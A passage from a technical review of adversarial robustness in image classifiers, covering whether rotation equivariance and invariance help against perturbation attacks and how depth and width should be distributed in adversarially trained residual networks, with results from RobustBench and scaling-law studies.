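is unchanged by every rotation, but its gradient has norm k·|cos(k‖x‖)|, which can reach k. With k = 100, the sign of f changes each time ‖x‖ grows by 0.031. Away from the origin, every input is therefore within 0.016 of a different class. An attacker only has to make the image very slightly brighter or darker, and this works equally well for every rotated version.

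Wang and colleagues also conclude that symmetry gives larger CLEVER scores, which estimate the distance to a wrong answer from the margin and the largest gradient near the image. Their proof sets this largest gradient equal to the gradient at the image. But nearby images generally lie outside the orbit, where the theorem does not constrain the gradient.

According to the second theorem, the gradient changes far more under the part of a perturbation perpendicular to the orbit than under the part along it. But an orbit of four separate images has no direction along it. Every small perturbation therefore counts as perpendicular, and the comparison is only between a perturbation and no perturbation at all.

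Continuous rotation does provide such a direction, but the theorem still fails. The function ½‖x‖² is unchanged by rotation, and its gradient at x is x, so a perturbation δ in any direction changes the gradient by exactly δ. The proof does not account for the gradient changing direction along the orbit while keeping its length. Even if the theorem were true, it would not protect the network, because the orbit of a CIFAR-10 image under continuous rotation is a curve. This leaves 3,071 of the 3,072 dimensions unconstrained, a limitation noted in the proof.

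Averaging is a more promising mechanism. Suppose an ordinary network classifies all four rotations of an image and averages the scores. If the four gradients, turned back to the original orientation, are equally long and perpendicular to one another, their average is half as long as each one. If all four versions also agree, the margin stays the same, so the estimated distance to a wrong answer doubles. But the reported effect is far larger. Under PGD, the 4-layer equivariant network was more accurate at a perturbation size of 0.10 than the plain network was at 0.01.

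*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (Schuchardt, Scholten and Günnemann, 2023) defines a prediction as robust if it responds correctly to a small perturbation followed by any transformation from the group. The paper proves that an equivariant model's prediction meets this definition if and only if it is robust to the small perturbation alone. Equivariance therefore extends an existing robustness guarantee to transformed inputs but does not provide one by itself. For example, if a network provably classifies an image correctly under every perturbation with an l2 norm of up to 0.25, and is also invariant to 90-degree rotations, the same proof covers all four rotations of each perturbed image.

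Their experiments on point clouds, sets of points that describe three-dimensional objects, show that models with the same symmetry can differ in robustness. They tested two classifiers, PointNet and DGCNN, that ignore the order of the points. To obtain robustness guarantees, they used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of the input and takes a majority vote. Both classifiers had an accuracy above 80%, but DGCNN had much higher certified accuracy.

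### How strong the attacks were

Wang and colleagues do not state the number of PGD steps, their size or the scale of the pixel values in their text or tables. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, an epsilon of 0.03 is about 7.7/255 and 0.10 is 25.5/255. Many programs instead divide each colour channel by its standard deviation, which is roughly a quarter of the full range on CIFAR-10. On that scale, the same epsilons are only about 1.9/255 and 6.4/255.

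The smaller budgets would make the results more believable. *Can we have it all?* (Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues, 2021) reports a PGD accuracy of 0.05% at 8/255 for an ordinary VGG-16 with standard training, so 52% at nearly the same budget would be extraordinary. Wang and colleagues' adversarially trained plain CNN also reached 54.0% under PGD at 0.03 and 42.1% at 0.05, whereas the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues reached only about 46% at 8/255. Either the budgets were smaller than they look or the attack was weak.

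If the plain and equivariant networks faced the same attack, scaling cannot explain the gap between them. However, the plain networks were unusually fragile. Wang and colleagues' plain networks kept at most 11% accuracy at a budget of 2.6/255 or less, while Galloway and colleagues measured 55.6% for an eight-layer VGG network without normalisation at about 2/255. Part of the apparent benefit of symmetry may therefore come from comparison with a weak baseline.

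The networks may also differ in other ways. The text and tables do not give parameter counts, and each block of the fully equivariant network contains batch normalisation and max-pooling. Unlike the 4-layer network, the 10-layer one cannot halve the grid after every convolution, because a 32-pixel image can be halved only five times. The main differences are unlikely to be due to chance, since Wang and colleagues trained each network from five random starts and the standard deviations were below 1 point.

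PGD was always more effective than FGSM, as it should be. At 0.10, FGSM left the 10-layer equivariant network with 44.9% accuracy and PGD with 12.5%, so the single-step results greatly overstate its robustness. Compared with the adversarially trained CNN, the equivariant network did slightly better under FGSM at 0.03 and 0.05 but worse under PGD at every budget with results for both:

| Epsilon | Adversarially trained CNN, PGD | Equivariant network, PGD |
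|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 67.0% | 65.0% |
| 0.02 | 60.4% | 58.9% |
| 0.03 | 54.0% | 52.4% |
| 0.05 | 42.1% | 37.8% |

A stronger attack might widen the difference. Wang and colleagues report no results with AutoAttack or a black-box attack, either of which could reveal gradient masking. In their slides, they also describe the method as competitive with adversarial training while using a fraction of the computation, but they state in the paper that they did not measure how much computation group convolutions require.

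The strongest reason for doubt comes from CIFAR-10C, a version of CIFAR-10 with 19 kinds of corruption such as blur, fog and noise. Wang and colleagues perturbed these images as well. At an epsilon of 0.01, the average accuracies were:

| Network | Average accuracy on CIFAR-10C |
|---|---|
| Plain | 7.3% |
| Parallel, rotation | 13.6% |
| Parallel, rotation and scale | 3.0% |
| Weighted | 3.0% |
| Cascaded | 2.8% |

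The network with rotation and scale branches, the best of the five on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, did worse than the plain one here. Even with a change of brightness, usually one of the milder corruptions, it was only 8.4% accurate, compared with 14.8% for the plain network. A network that is still about 65% accurate under attack should not lose most of that accuracy when the brightness changes. The discrepancy might be due to different attack settings or to gradient masking that disappears once the images change. Either way, the result contradicts the abstract's claim of consistent improvement on all three datasets.

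### Attacks that rotate and shift the image

Building a symmetry into a network should help most against attacks that use the same kind of transformation. *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, 2018) tested this with shifts of up to 3 pixels and rotations of up to 10 degrees. The paper compared a 44-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a version that uses group convolutions, with widths adjusted so that both had 2.6 million parameters. The table shows how often the attacks fooled each network on images it had originally classified correctly.

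| Attack | ResNet | Group-equivariant ResNet |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | 77.9% | 52.1% |
| Shift | 88.8% | 66.5% |
| Rotation and shift | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| Local distortion | 83.4% | 83.1% |

The symmetric network also had a lower clean error, 6.1% instead of 8.9%. But the table may exaggerate the difference in robustness, because the ordinary ResNet seems to have behaved unusually. The attacks rarely fooled it on pictures of birds, and larger rotations were hardly more successful than small ones. Dumont and colleagues suggest that the network had learned nearly invariant features for birds. Another possibility is that it labelled almost every transformed image "bird", which would give the attacks a success rate of about 90% on a dataset with ten equally common classes.

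On MNIST, a group-equivariant network reduced the success rate of attacks that combine rotations and shifts from 6.2% to 3.4%. A harmonic network raised it to 20.5%, even though it is designed to be equivariant to rotations by any angle.

Dumont and colleagues found that symmetry gave no significant benefit against pixel changes. FGSM and DeepFool fooled both the symmetric and the ordinary networks almost completely. This conflicts with the FGSM results of Wang and colleagues, but it is weak evidence that symmetry has no effect. DeepFool does not cap the size of its perturbations, so its success rate is a poor measure of robustness, and Dumont and colleagues do not report how large the perturbations were.

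### When invariance reduces robustness

A network that must ignore a transformation cannot use the information that the transformation changes, and the remaining information may be easier to disturb. *Shift Invariance Can Reduce Adversarial Robustness* (Singla, Ge and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two images of d pixels. Both are zero everywhere except at one shared position, where one image has the value 1 and the other −1. A linear classifier can separate them using that pixel alone, and an attacker must then change it by 1 to reach the decision boundary.

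Now suppose the classifier must also recognise the dot at every other position, with shifts that wrap around the edges. It has to give all pixels the same weight, so it can use only their sum, which is 1 for one class and −1 for the other. The attacker can bring the sum to zero by changing every pixel by 1/d, a perturbation with an l2 norm of

√d × 1/d = 1/√d.

For an MNIST-sized image with 784 pixels, the distance to the boundary falls from 1 to 0.036. Singla and colleagues prove that any shift-invariant linear classifier can separate classes only by average brightness. A very wide two-layer CNN with global average pooling learns the same boundary for the two dots.

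Invariance to the four rotations reduces robustness much less in this example. An off-centre dot can reach only four positions, so the classifier can put equal weight on those four pixels and none on the rest. The distance to the boundary is then 0.5, regardless of image size.

To test the effect on real images, Singla and colleagues trained one-layer CNNs on MNIST and varied the padding around the image, which controls how shift-invariant the network is. The share of shifted images that received the same label as the original rose from 18% with no padding to 98% with the most padding. The more invariant networks were less robust to PGD attacks. On ImageNet, AlexNet was both the least shift-invariant and the most robust of the CNNs they compared. It is also much shallower and less accurate than the others, so the ImageNet comparison is weaker evidence than the padding experiment.

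Invariance can also help, depending on the data. Singla and colleagues constructed one dataset from random perpendicular vectors and another from waves of different frequencies. With 50 vectors per class, the average l2 perturbation needed to fool each network was:

| Data | Fully connected network | Shift-invariant CNN |
|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | 0.113 | 0.033 |
| Waves | 0.129 | 0.272 |

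Shifting a random vector produces vectors in many new directions, which brings the classes closer together. A shifted wave, however, is still a combination of a sine and a cosine of the same frequency, so shifting it adds no new directions. Whether invariance makes a network more vulnerable therefore depends on how far apart the transformed images of different classes are.

Kamath and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they trained networks on randomly rotated images. As they widened the range of training rotations, the networks kept their predictions on more of the rotated test images but on fewer of the images perturbed by PGD. The average distance to the decision boundary also fell. Both ordinary and group-equivariant networks showed this pattern, so group convolution does not remove the trade-off.

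They also prove a limit in a simplified model with one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature matches the class with probability p and does not change under rotation. The weak features are accurate only in combination, and an attacker can reverse them all with a small change to each. If accuracy on rotated inputs is at least 1 − η, accuracy under attack is at most

1 − (1 − p)(1 − η)/p.

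The trade-off is severe only if the strong feature is unreliable. With 95% accuracy on rotated inputs, the limit is 37% for p = 0.6 but 89% for p = 0.9.

Adversarial training can make a network robust to both rotations and pixel changes, but with a trade-off. The table gives Kamath and colleagues' results for an ordinary VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, with random rotations of up to 180 degrees in either direction and a PGD budget of 8/255.

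| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on rotated images | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 92.9% | 34.0% | 0.05% |
| Standard, with rotations | 85.0% | 83.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 80.1% | 33.1% | 44.9% |
| Adversarial, with rotations | 54.6% | 53.7% | 32.8% |
| Gradual, after standard training with rotations | 66.6% | 63.0% | 37.2% |

Adding rotations to adversarial training lowered PGD accuracy by 12 points and clean accuracy by 25. Of the images each network classified correctly without an attack, the network trained with rotations still classified about 60% correctly under PGD, compared with 56% for the network trained without them. The drop in PGD accuracy therefore reflects a harder classification task more than greater sensitivity to perturbations.

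The gradual method, CuSP, increases the range of rotations and the size of the perturbations each time the learning rate drops. It did better on all three measures than training on both at full strength from the start. Training for the two goals one after the other failed because the network lost most of what it had learned from the first. For instance, standard training on rotated images reduced the PGD accuracy of an adversarially trained network to zero. *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations* (2022) likewise found that even its best method of joint training fell short of specialised networks in all but one of the settings tested.

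## How depth should be distributed under adversarial training

Most of the evidence that extra layers make a plain CNN easier to fool comes from standard training. Under adversarial training, added depth often improves robustness, depending on where the layers go. In residual networks, which researchers have tested most, the early and middle stages benefit from more layers, while the last stage usually does better with fewer.

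### Why adversarial training needs more capacity

Under adversarial training, a network must correctly classify each image under every allowed perturbation, which can require a more complicated decision boundary than classifying the original images alone.

Suppose a dataset of two-pixel images has points (0, 0) and (2, 2) in class A and (1.5, 0.5) in class B. A straight line can separate the classes. With an l-infinity budget of 0.5, however, an attacker can move the class A points to (0.5, −0.5) and (2.5, 1.5), which puts the class B point exactly halfway between them. No straight line can then classify all three correctly, but a bent boundary can, because the squares within which the attacker can move each point don't overlap.

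Extra layers help a network form such boundaries. They can still amplify perturbations, but adversarial training penalises this directly, so added depth can do more good than harm.

### From 152 to 638 layers

To test how far this extends, Xie and Yuille added residual blocks to the ResNet-152 from their ImageNet normalisation experiments. They trained only on adversarial images and kept the same perturbation budget (16/255) and 2,000-step targeted attack.

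| Layers | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 152 | 42.2% | 62.1% |
| 200 | 43.8% | 63.5% |
| 338 | 44.6% | 65.4% |
| 518 | 46.2% | 66.7% |
| 638 | 46.7% | 67.2% |

Xie and Yuille found that going from 152 to 338 layers raised robust accuracy by 2.4 points under adversarial training, but raised clean accuracy by only 0.5 points under standard training. They conclude that networks usually considered deep are still too shallow to fit adversarial images. The paper's text gives the deepest network's clean accuracy as 68.7%, while its table gives 67.2%.

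The clean accuracies support this explanation. Clean accuracy rose about as much as robust accuracy, so robust accuracy was 68% of clean accuracy at 152 layers and 69% at 638. The deeper networks were mainly better at classifying images in general, and hardly better at keeping a correct prediction under attack.

The gain was also modest for such a large increase in depth. Halving the batch size raised the robust accuracy of ResNet-152 by 1.1 points, about a quarter of the gain from adding 486 layers. Xie and Yuille did not train wider networks with the same number of parameters, so the benefit may come from the added parameters rather than from depth itself.

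### A grid of 125 networks

*Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks*, by Hanxun Huang and colleagues, studies where layers are placed separately from how many there are. It starts from WRN-34-10, a wide residual network (WideResNet) with 34 layers and ten times the usual number of channels. The network has three stages, each with five residual blocks of two convolutions. Each later stage has a smaller spatial grid and twice as many channels as the one before it.

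They gave each stage 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 blocks, for 125 combinations, and trained every network on CIFAR-10 with PGD at 8/255. The table shows the five most robust networks and the original network, with accuracy under 20-step PGD. The layer counts follow from the number of blocks.

| Blocks per stage | Layers | Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9-7-1 | 38 | 22.19 million | 86.84% | 54.03% |
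| 9-9-1 | 42 | 25.88 million | 86.90% | 53.65% |
| 7-9-3 | 42 | 39.71 million | 86.91% | 53.16% |
| 7-7-1 | 34 | 21.27 million | 87.01% | 52.97% |
| 7-5-1 | 30 | 17.58 million | 86.82% | 52.93% |
| 5-5-5 (original) | 34 | 46.16 million | 87.06% | 51.43% |

The original network ranked only 45th. The best network is slightly deeper but has fewer than half as many parameters, because it has fewer blocks in the last stage, where each block has 16 times as many weights as one in the first. The 7-7-1 network best isolates the effect of where the layers are placed, because it has as many layers as the original and needs about the same computation. Its PGD accuracy was 1.5 points higher. Clean accuracy was almost the same in all six networks, so it cannot explain the differences in PGD accuracy.

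Changing one stage at a time gave the same pattern. With five blocks in each of the other two stages, removing blocks from the first or second stage lowered robustness, while removing them from the third raised it. But removing the third stage altogether made the network about 2 points less robust than the original.

Small differences in the table mean little. The paper's width experiments report a PGD accuracy of 52.04% for the same original network, 0.6 points higher than in the table, presumably from another training run. Picking the best of 125 networks also favours lucky runs. The lead of 9-7-1 over the original is large enough to be convincing, but its lead over 9-9-1 is not.

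### Narrowing the last stage

Reducing the width of the last stage worked as well as removing blocks from it. Hanxun Huang and colleagues kept five blocks per stage and lowered the last stage's width factor from its usual value of 10:

| Width factors | Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10-10-10 | 46.16 million | 87.13% | 52.04% |
| 10-10-8 | 33.80 million | 87.17% | 52.62% |
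| 10-10-6 | 24.10 million | 86.80% | 53.57% |
| 10-10-4 | 17.05 million | 87.03% | 54.28% |
| 10-10-2 | 12.66 million | 86.79% | 53.95% |

Narrowing the first or second stage lowered robustness until the width factor reached 4, and reducing it further to 2 made little difference. Making the last stage both shallower and narrower brought no extra benefit. A network with one block and a width factor of 2 in that stage was only about as robust as the original. None of the 25 combinations of the five best depth settings and the five best width settings did better than 10-10-4 alone.

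They then scaled the widths of the 10-10-4 network up and down. At half the width, it had 4.27 million parameters and a PGD accuracy of 54.07%, which is better than the original, unmodified network with a tenth of the parameters. At a quarter of the width, accuracy fell to 50.90%. Doubling the width produced a network called WRN-34-R, which had four times the parameters (68 million) but raised accuracy only from 54.99% to 55.35%.

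### How perturbations grow from block to block

To find out why a smaller last stage helps, Hanxun Huang and colleagues measured how strongly adversarial perturbations change the output of each block. For each test image x, a PGD attack looks for the perturbed image x′ that maximises

‖f(x) − f(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖∞,

where f is the part of the network from the input to the end of that block. The average over all images is the empirical Lipschitz constant.

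This constant rose from block to block within each stage and fell at the transition to the next stage. Making the last stage shallower or narrower lowered the constant for the whole network, and attacks changed fewer predictions. Narrowing the first stage reduced the constant in that stage but not at the network's output. Narrowing the second stage reduced it both in that stage and at the output, but did not improve accuracy or robustness. WRN-34-R had larger constants in its wide early stages than a standard network of similar size, but a smaller one at the output.

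These measurements fit the idea that the last stage affects the final amplification most, which Hanxun Huang and colleagues attribute to its closeness to the output. Their bounds for random weights don't predict a larger effect for the last stage, since every layer contributes a factor to the product regardless of its position.

The values for individual blocks, however, are hard to compare. The l1 norm adds up the changes to all the features, so a wider block tends to have a larger value even if no single feature has become more sensitive. The number of features halves between stages, which may explain part of the drop there. Only the values at the ten class scores avoid this problem, and even those do not account for the margin.

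Low amplification alone did not make a network robust either. The 10-10-4 network at a quarter of its width had a much smaller constant and more stable predictions than the larger versions, but it classified fewer clean images correctly and was less robust overall.

### Smaller gains under AutoAttack

The redesigned networks have a smaller advantage under a stronger attack. The next table compares them, with their new width rule, to standard networks. WRN-34-12 is a standard network with about as many parameters as the redesigned WRN-34-R. TRADES and MART are variants of adversarial training. The scores come from each network's best checkpoint.

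| Networks on CIFAR-10 | Training | PGD accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 → VGG-11-R | Standard adversarial | 45.46% → 45.97% | 39.84% → 40.65% |
| WRN-34-12 → WRN-34-R | Standard adversarial | 53.09% → 55.35% | 49.18% → 50.03% |
| WRN-34-12 → WRN-34-R | TRADES | 56.01% → 57.66% | 51.83% → 53.46% |
| WRN-34-12 → WRN-34-R | MART | 57.95% → 59.13% | 51.21% → 52.48% |
| WRN-34-12 → WRN-34-R | With 500,000 extra images | 65.56% → 66.51% | 60.96% → 61.56% |

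With standard adversarial training, WRN-34-R's advantage fell from 2.3 points under PGD to 0.9 under AutoAttack. The new design did better in every AutoAttack comparison, so chance is unlikely to explain the whole pattern. But WRN-34-R needs about twice as much computation as WRN-34-12, even though their parameter counts are matched.

VGG-11 is the only plain CNN in these comparisons. Its redesigned version gained 0.8 points under AutoAttack with 37% fewer parameters, but lost half a point of clean accuracy. The gain is hardly larger than the difference between the two results for the original WRN-34-10. The experiment suggests that a plain network can do without part of its last stage, but it is weak evidence that removing that part improves robustness.

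### RobustResNets

*Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, by Shihua Huang and colleagues, extends the search to more than 1,200 adversarially trained networks. They tested 343 depth settings and 512 width settings on CIFAR-10 and found no substantial correlation between robustness and total depth or width. But networks that needed the same amount of computation differed a lot in robustness, depending on how their layers and channels were distributed.

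The best networks had blocks in the ratio 2:2:1 across the three stages and width factors in the ratio 2:2.5:1. Shihua Huang and colleagues then varied the balance between depth and width at a fixed computing cost. They describe this balance as

r = total blocks / (total blocks + total width factors).

Robustness improved up to about r = 0.7 and then fell quickly. WRN-34-10 has 15 blocks and width factors that add up to 30, so its r is 15/(15 + 30) = 0.33. The smallest network built by the new rule, WRN-A1, has 14, 14 and 7 blocks with width factors of 5, 7 and 3, so its r is 35/(35 + 15) = 0.7. It was more robust than the standard WRN-70-16, with a fourteenth of the parameters and an eighth of the computation.

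The value 0.7 depends on the units used to measure depth and width. A width factor of 1 means 16 channels in the first stage and 64 in the third, and a block can contain two or more convolutions. The rule is therefore specific to this family of networks.

They also redesigned the residual block. The table shows how each change affected PGD accuracy in a network with about 265 million parameters.

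| Block | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|
| Basic: two 3×3 convolutions | 56.78% |
| Bottleneck: 1×1, 3×3 and 1×1 convolutions | 57.49% |
| Plus parallel groups of channels | 57.50% |
| Plus hierarchical convolution | 59.48% |
| Plus residual squeeze-and-excitation | 60.48% |

Hierarchical convolution brought the largest gain. It splits the channels into groups and feeds each group's output into the next. This also lengthens the chain of convolutions inside a block, so part of the gain may come from the added depth. Squeeze-and-excitation multiplies each channel by a factor calculated from the whole feature map. Its usual form lowered robustness, but a version with a skip connection around it helped.

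The RobustResNets combine the new block with the scaling rule. Trained with TRADES, the smallest reached 54.42% accuracy under AutoAttack with 19 million parameters, compared with 53.23% for WRN-34-R with 68 million. The largest reached 56.29% with 147 million parameters, compared with 52.80% for WRN-70-16 with 267 million. These figures are averages over three training runs, so they are more reliable than the results from single networks.

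### Robust Principles on ImageNet

Peng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Principles*, looked for a rule that also works on ImageNet, where networks usually have four stages instead of three. They trained randomly generated networks of about the same size as ResNet-50, with three to six stages, and described each one by its width–depth ratio:

(1/(n − 1)) Σᵢ Wᵢ/Dᵢ, for i = 1 to n − 1.

Here n is the number of stages, Wᵢ is the number of channels in the 3×3 convolutions of stage i, and Dᵢ is the number of blocks in that stage. The sum leaves out the last stage, which is kept small because of the earlier findings. The most robust networks had ratios between 7.5 and 13.5. Robustness declined at higher ratios, and training became unstable at ratios near 0.

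ResNet-50 has a width-to-depth ratio of 32. Peng and colleagues changed its blocks per stage from 3-4-6-3 to 5-8-13-1 and made the stages narrower, which kept the number of parameters at about 26 million. With a fast form of adversarial training, this raised accuracy against PGD attacks at 4/255 from 30.59% to 33.87%. Adding more gradual downsampling at the start, squeeze-and-excitation and a smooth activation function (SiLU) raised it to 39.65%. The change in depth and width accounts for about a third of the total gain.

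With standard adversarial training, the complete redesign raised ResNet-50's AutoAttack accuracy on ImageNet from 34.96% to 44.14% and its clean accuracy from 63.87% to 70.17%. It also raised a wide ResNet-101's AutoAttack accuracy from 42.00% to 48.94% while reducing its parameter count.

### Where the rules agree and differ

All three studies recommend a small last stage and found that the distribution of layers matters in a network of a given size. Peng and colleagues' ratio allows a closer comparison of the designs. The values below follow from the networks' block and channel counts.

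| Network | Blocks per stage | Width–depth ratio |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-34-10 | 5-5-5 | 48 |
| Best depth setting in the grid of 125 | 9-7-1 | 32 |
| WRN-34-10 with a narrow last stage | 5-5-5 | 48 |
| WRN-A1 | 14-14-7 | 11 |
| ResNet-50 | 3-4-6-3 | 32 |
| ResNet-50 redesigned by Peng and colleagues | 5-8-13-1 | 9 |

WRN-A1 falls within the range that Peng and colleagues recommend, although it comes from a different search on a different dataset. This agreement is good evidence that adversarially trained residual networks should be deeper and narrower than the usual designs.

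Hanxun Huang and colleagues drew different advice from their grid of 125 networks. They recommend narrowing only the last stage, which leaves the ratio at 48, and they found no successful way to combine changes in depth and width. But their grid stopped at nine blocks per stage and kept the early stages wide, so it did not include networks like WRN-A1.

The studies also disagree about details of the block. Peng and colleagues found that ordinary squeeze-and-excitation helps on ImageNet, and suspect that Shihua Huang and colleagues compressed the channel information too much. But when Peng and colleagues tested the same compression on a WideResNet, accuracy did not fall below the baseline, so excessive compression cannot fully explain the disagreement. SiLU helped consistently in *Robust Principles*, but in the RobustResNets study it helped only with longer and more advanced training.

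The advice to build deep, narrow networks may not apply to plain CNNs. Kumano and colleagues found that adversarial training could make such networks untrainable without skip connections, and that width helped far more than depth even when skip connections were added. The rules also may not hold under standard training, since adversarial training makes it hard to isolate what the architecture itself contributes, as *NERO-Net* (2026) points out.

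### The leading networks

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks published networks by robust accuracy, measured with AutoAttack or a stronger attack if one is known. The table shows a selection of the models it lists. The perturbation budgets are 8/255 for CIFAR and 4/255 for ImageNet. "Ra" marks the redesigned networks of Peng and colleagues.

| Dataset | Network | Rank | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
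|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-94-16 | 1 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-82-8 | 3 | 93.11% | 71.59% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ra WRN-70-16 | 4 | 93.27% | 71.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-70-16 | 5 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-A4 | 14 | 91.58% | 65.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | WRN-34-R | 24 | 91.23% | 62.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | WRN-70-16 | 1 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| ImageNet | Swin-L | 1 | 78.62% | 59.68% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L | 5 | 78.02% | 58.48% |
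| ImageNet | Ra WRN-101-2 | 17 | 73.44% | 48.94% |

The newest CIFAR-10 entries in this list date from 2024, but Brau and colleagues still gave about 74% as the best result in 2026. The leading network, WRN-94-16, follows none of the three design rules and has 15 blocks in every stage, including the last.

On ImageNet, the top-ranked entry is a transformer, which relies on attention instead of convolutions. The highest-ranked single CNN, ConvNeXt-L, has most of its blocks in the third of four stages and few in the last, which fits the rules. However, these networks also differ from older ones in size and training, so the distribution of depth may not be the reason for their high scores.

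### Depth compared with data, compute and width

On CIFAR-10, extra training images have improved robustness much more than new architectures. In Peng and colleagues' experiments, a WRN-70-16 reached 65.02% accuracy under AutoAttack with one million generated images and 70.69% with 50 million. Redesigning the network added 1.31 points with one million images but only 0.38 with 50 million. For the smaller WRN-28-10, the redesign added 3.45 points with one million images. A good distribution of depth therefore seems to matter most when the network is small or the data are limited.

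Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied this trade-off systematically. They trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million generated images, and fitted the loss as

A/N^α + B/D^β + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and E is a loss that no amount of scaling removes. B and E depend on the quality of the generated images. The fit suggests that the two should grow at roughly the same rate. With 100 times as much computation, the best network would have about nine times as many parameters and see about eleven times as many images.

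The formula includes depth and width only through the parameter count N, so it cannot be used to choose how to divide parameters between them. WRN-82-8 beat WRN-70-16 by 0.9 points with the same training computation and less than a third of the parameters. It is deeper and half as wide, as the design rules recommend, but Bartoldson and colleagues chose it because a smaller network can train on more images with the same computation. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of the network's shape from the effect of training a smaller network on more images.

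Scaling also has limits. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, found that extra computation improves adversarial training less than standard training. Bartoldson and colleagues predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off near 90%, and estimate that reaching it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. Part of the remaining error comes from the test itself. They judged that 727 of the 2,629 attacked images that WRN-94-16 misclassified no longer clearly showed the original class, though only three people and one AI model did the checking.

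Studies from 2026 have not established a separate benefit of depth. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (2026) compared a ResNet-50 with a 70-layer WideResNet and found that adversarial training settings affected the size of successful perturbations more than architecture did. In small networks trained adversarially on 1,000 MNIST images, *Concave Certificates* (2026) found that extra depth or width did not greatly widen the gap between training and test accuracy. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) reports that wider fully connected networks make more stable predictions, with similar trends at four and eight layers, but it used standard rather than adversarial training.

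Better architectures have not eliminated the loss of clean accuracy either. *VanillaBench* (2026) compared robust networks with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture and found that the robust ones were substantially less accurate on clean data.
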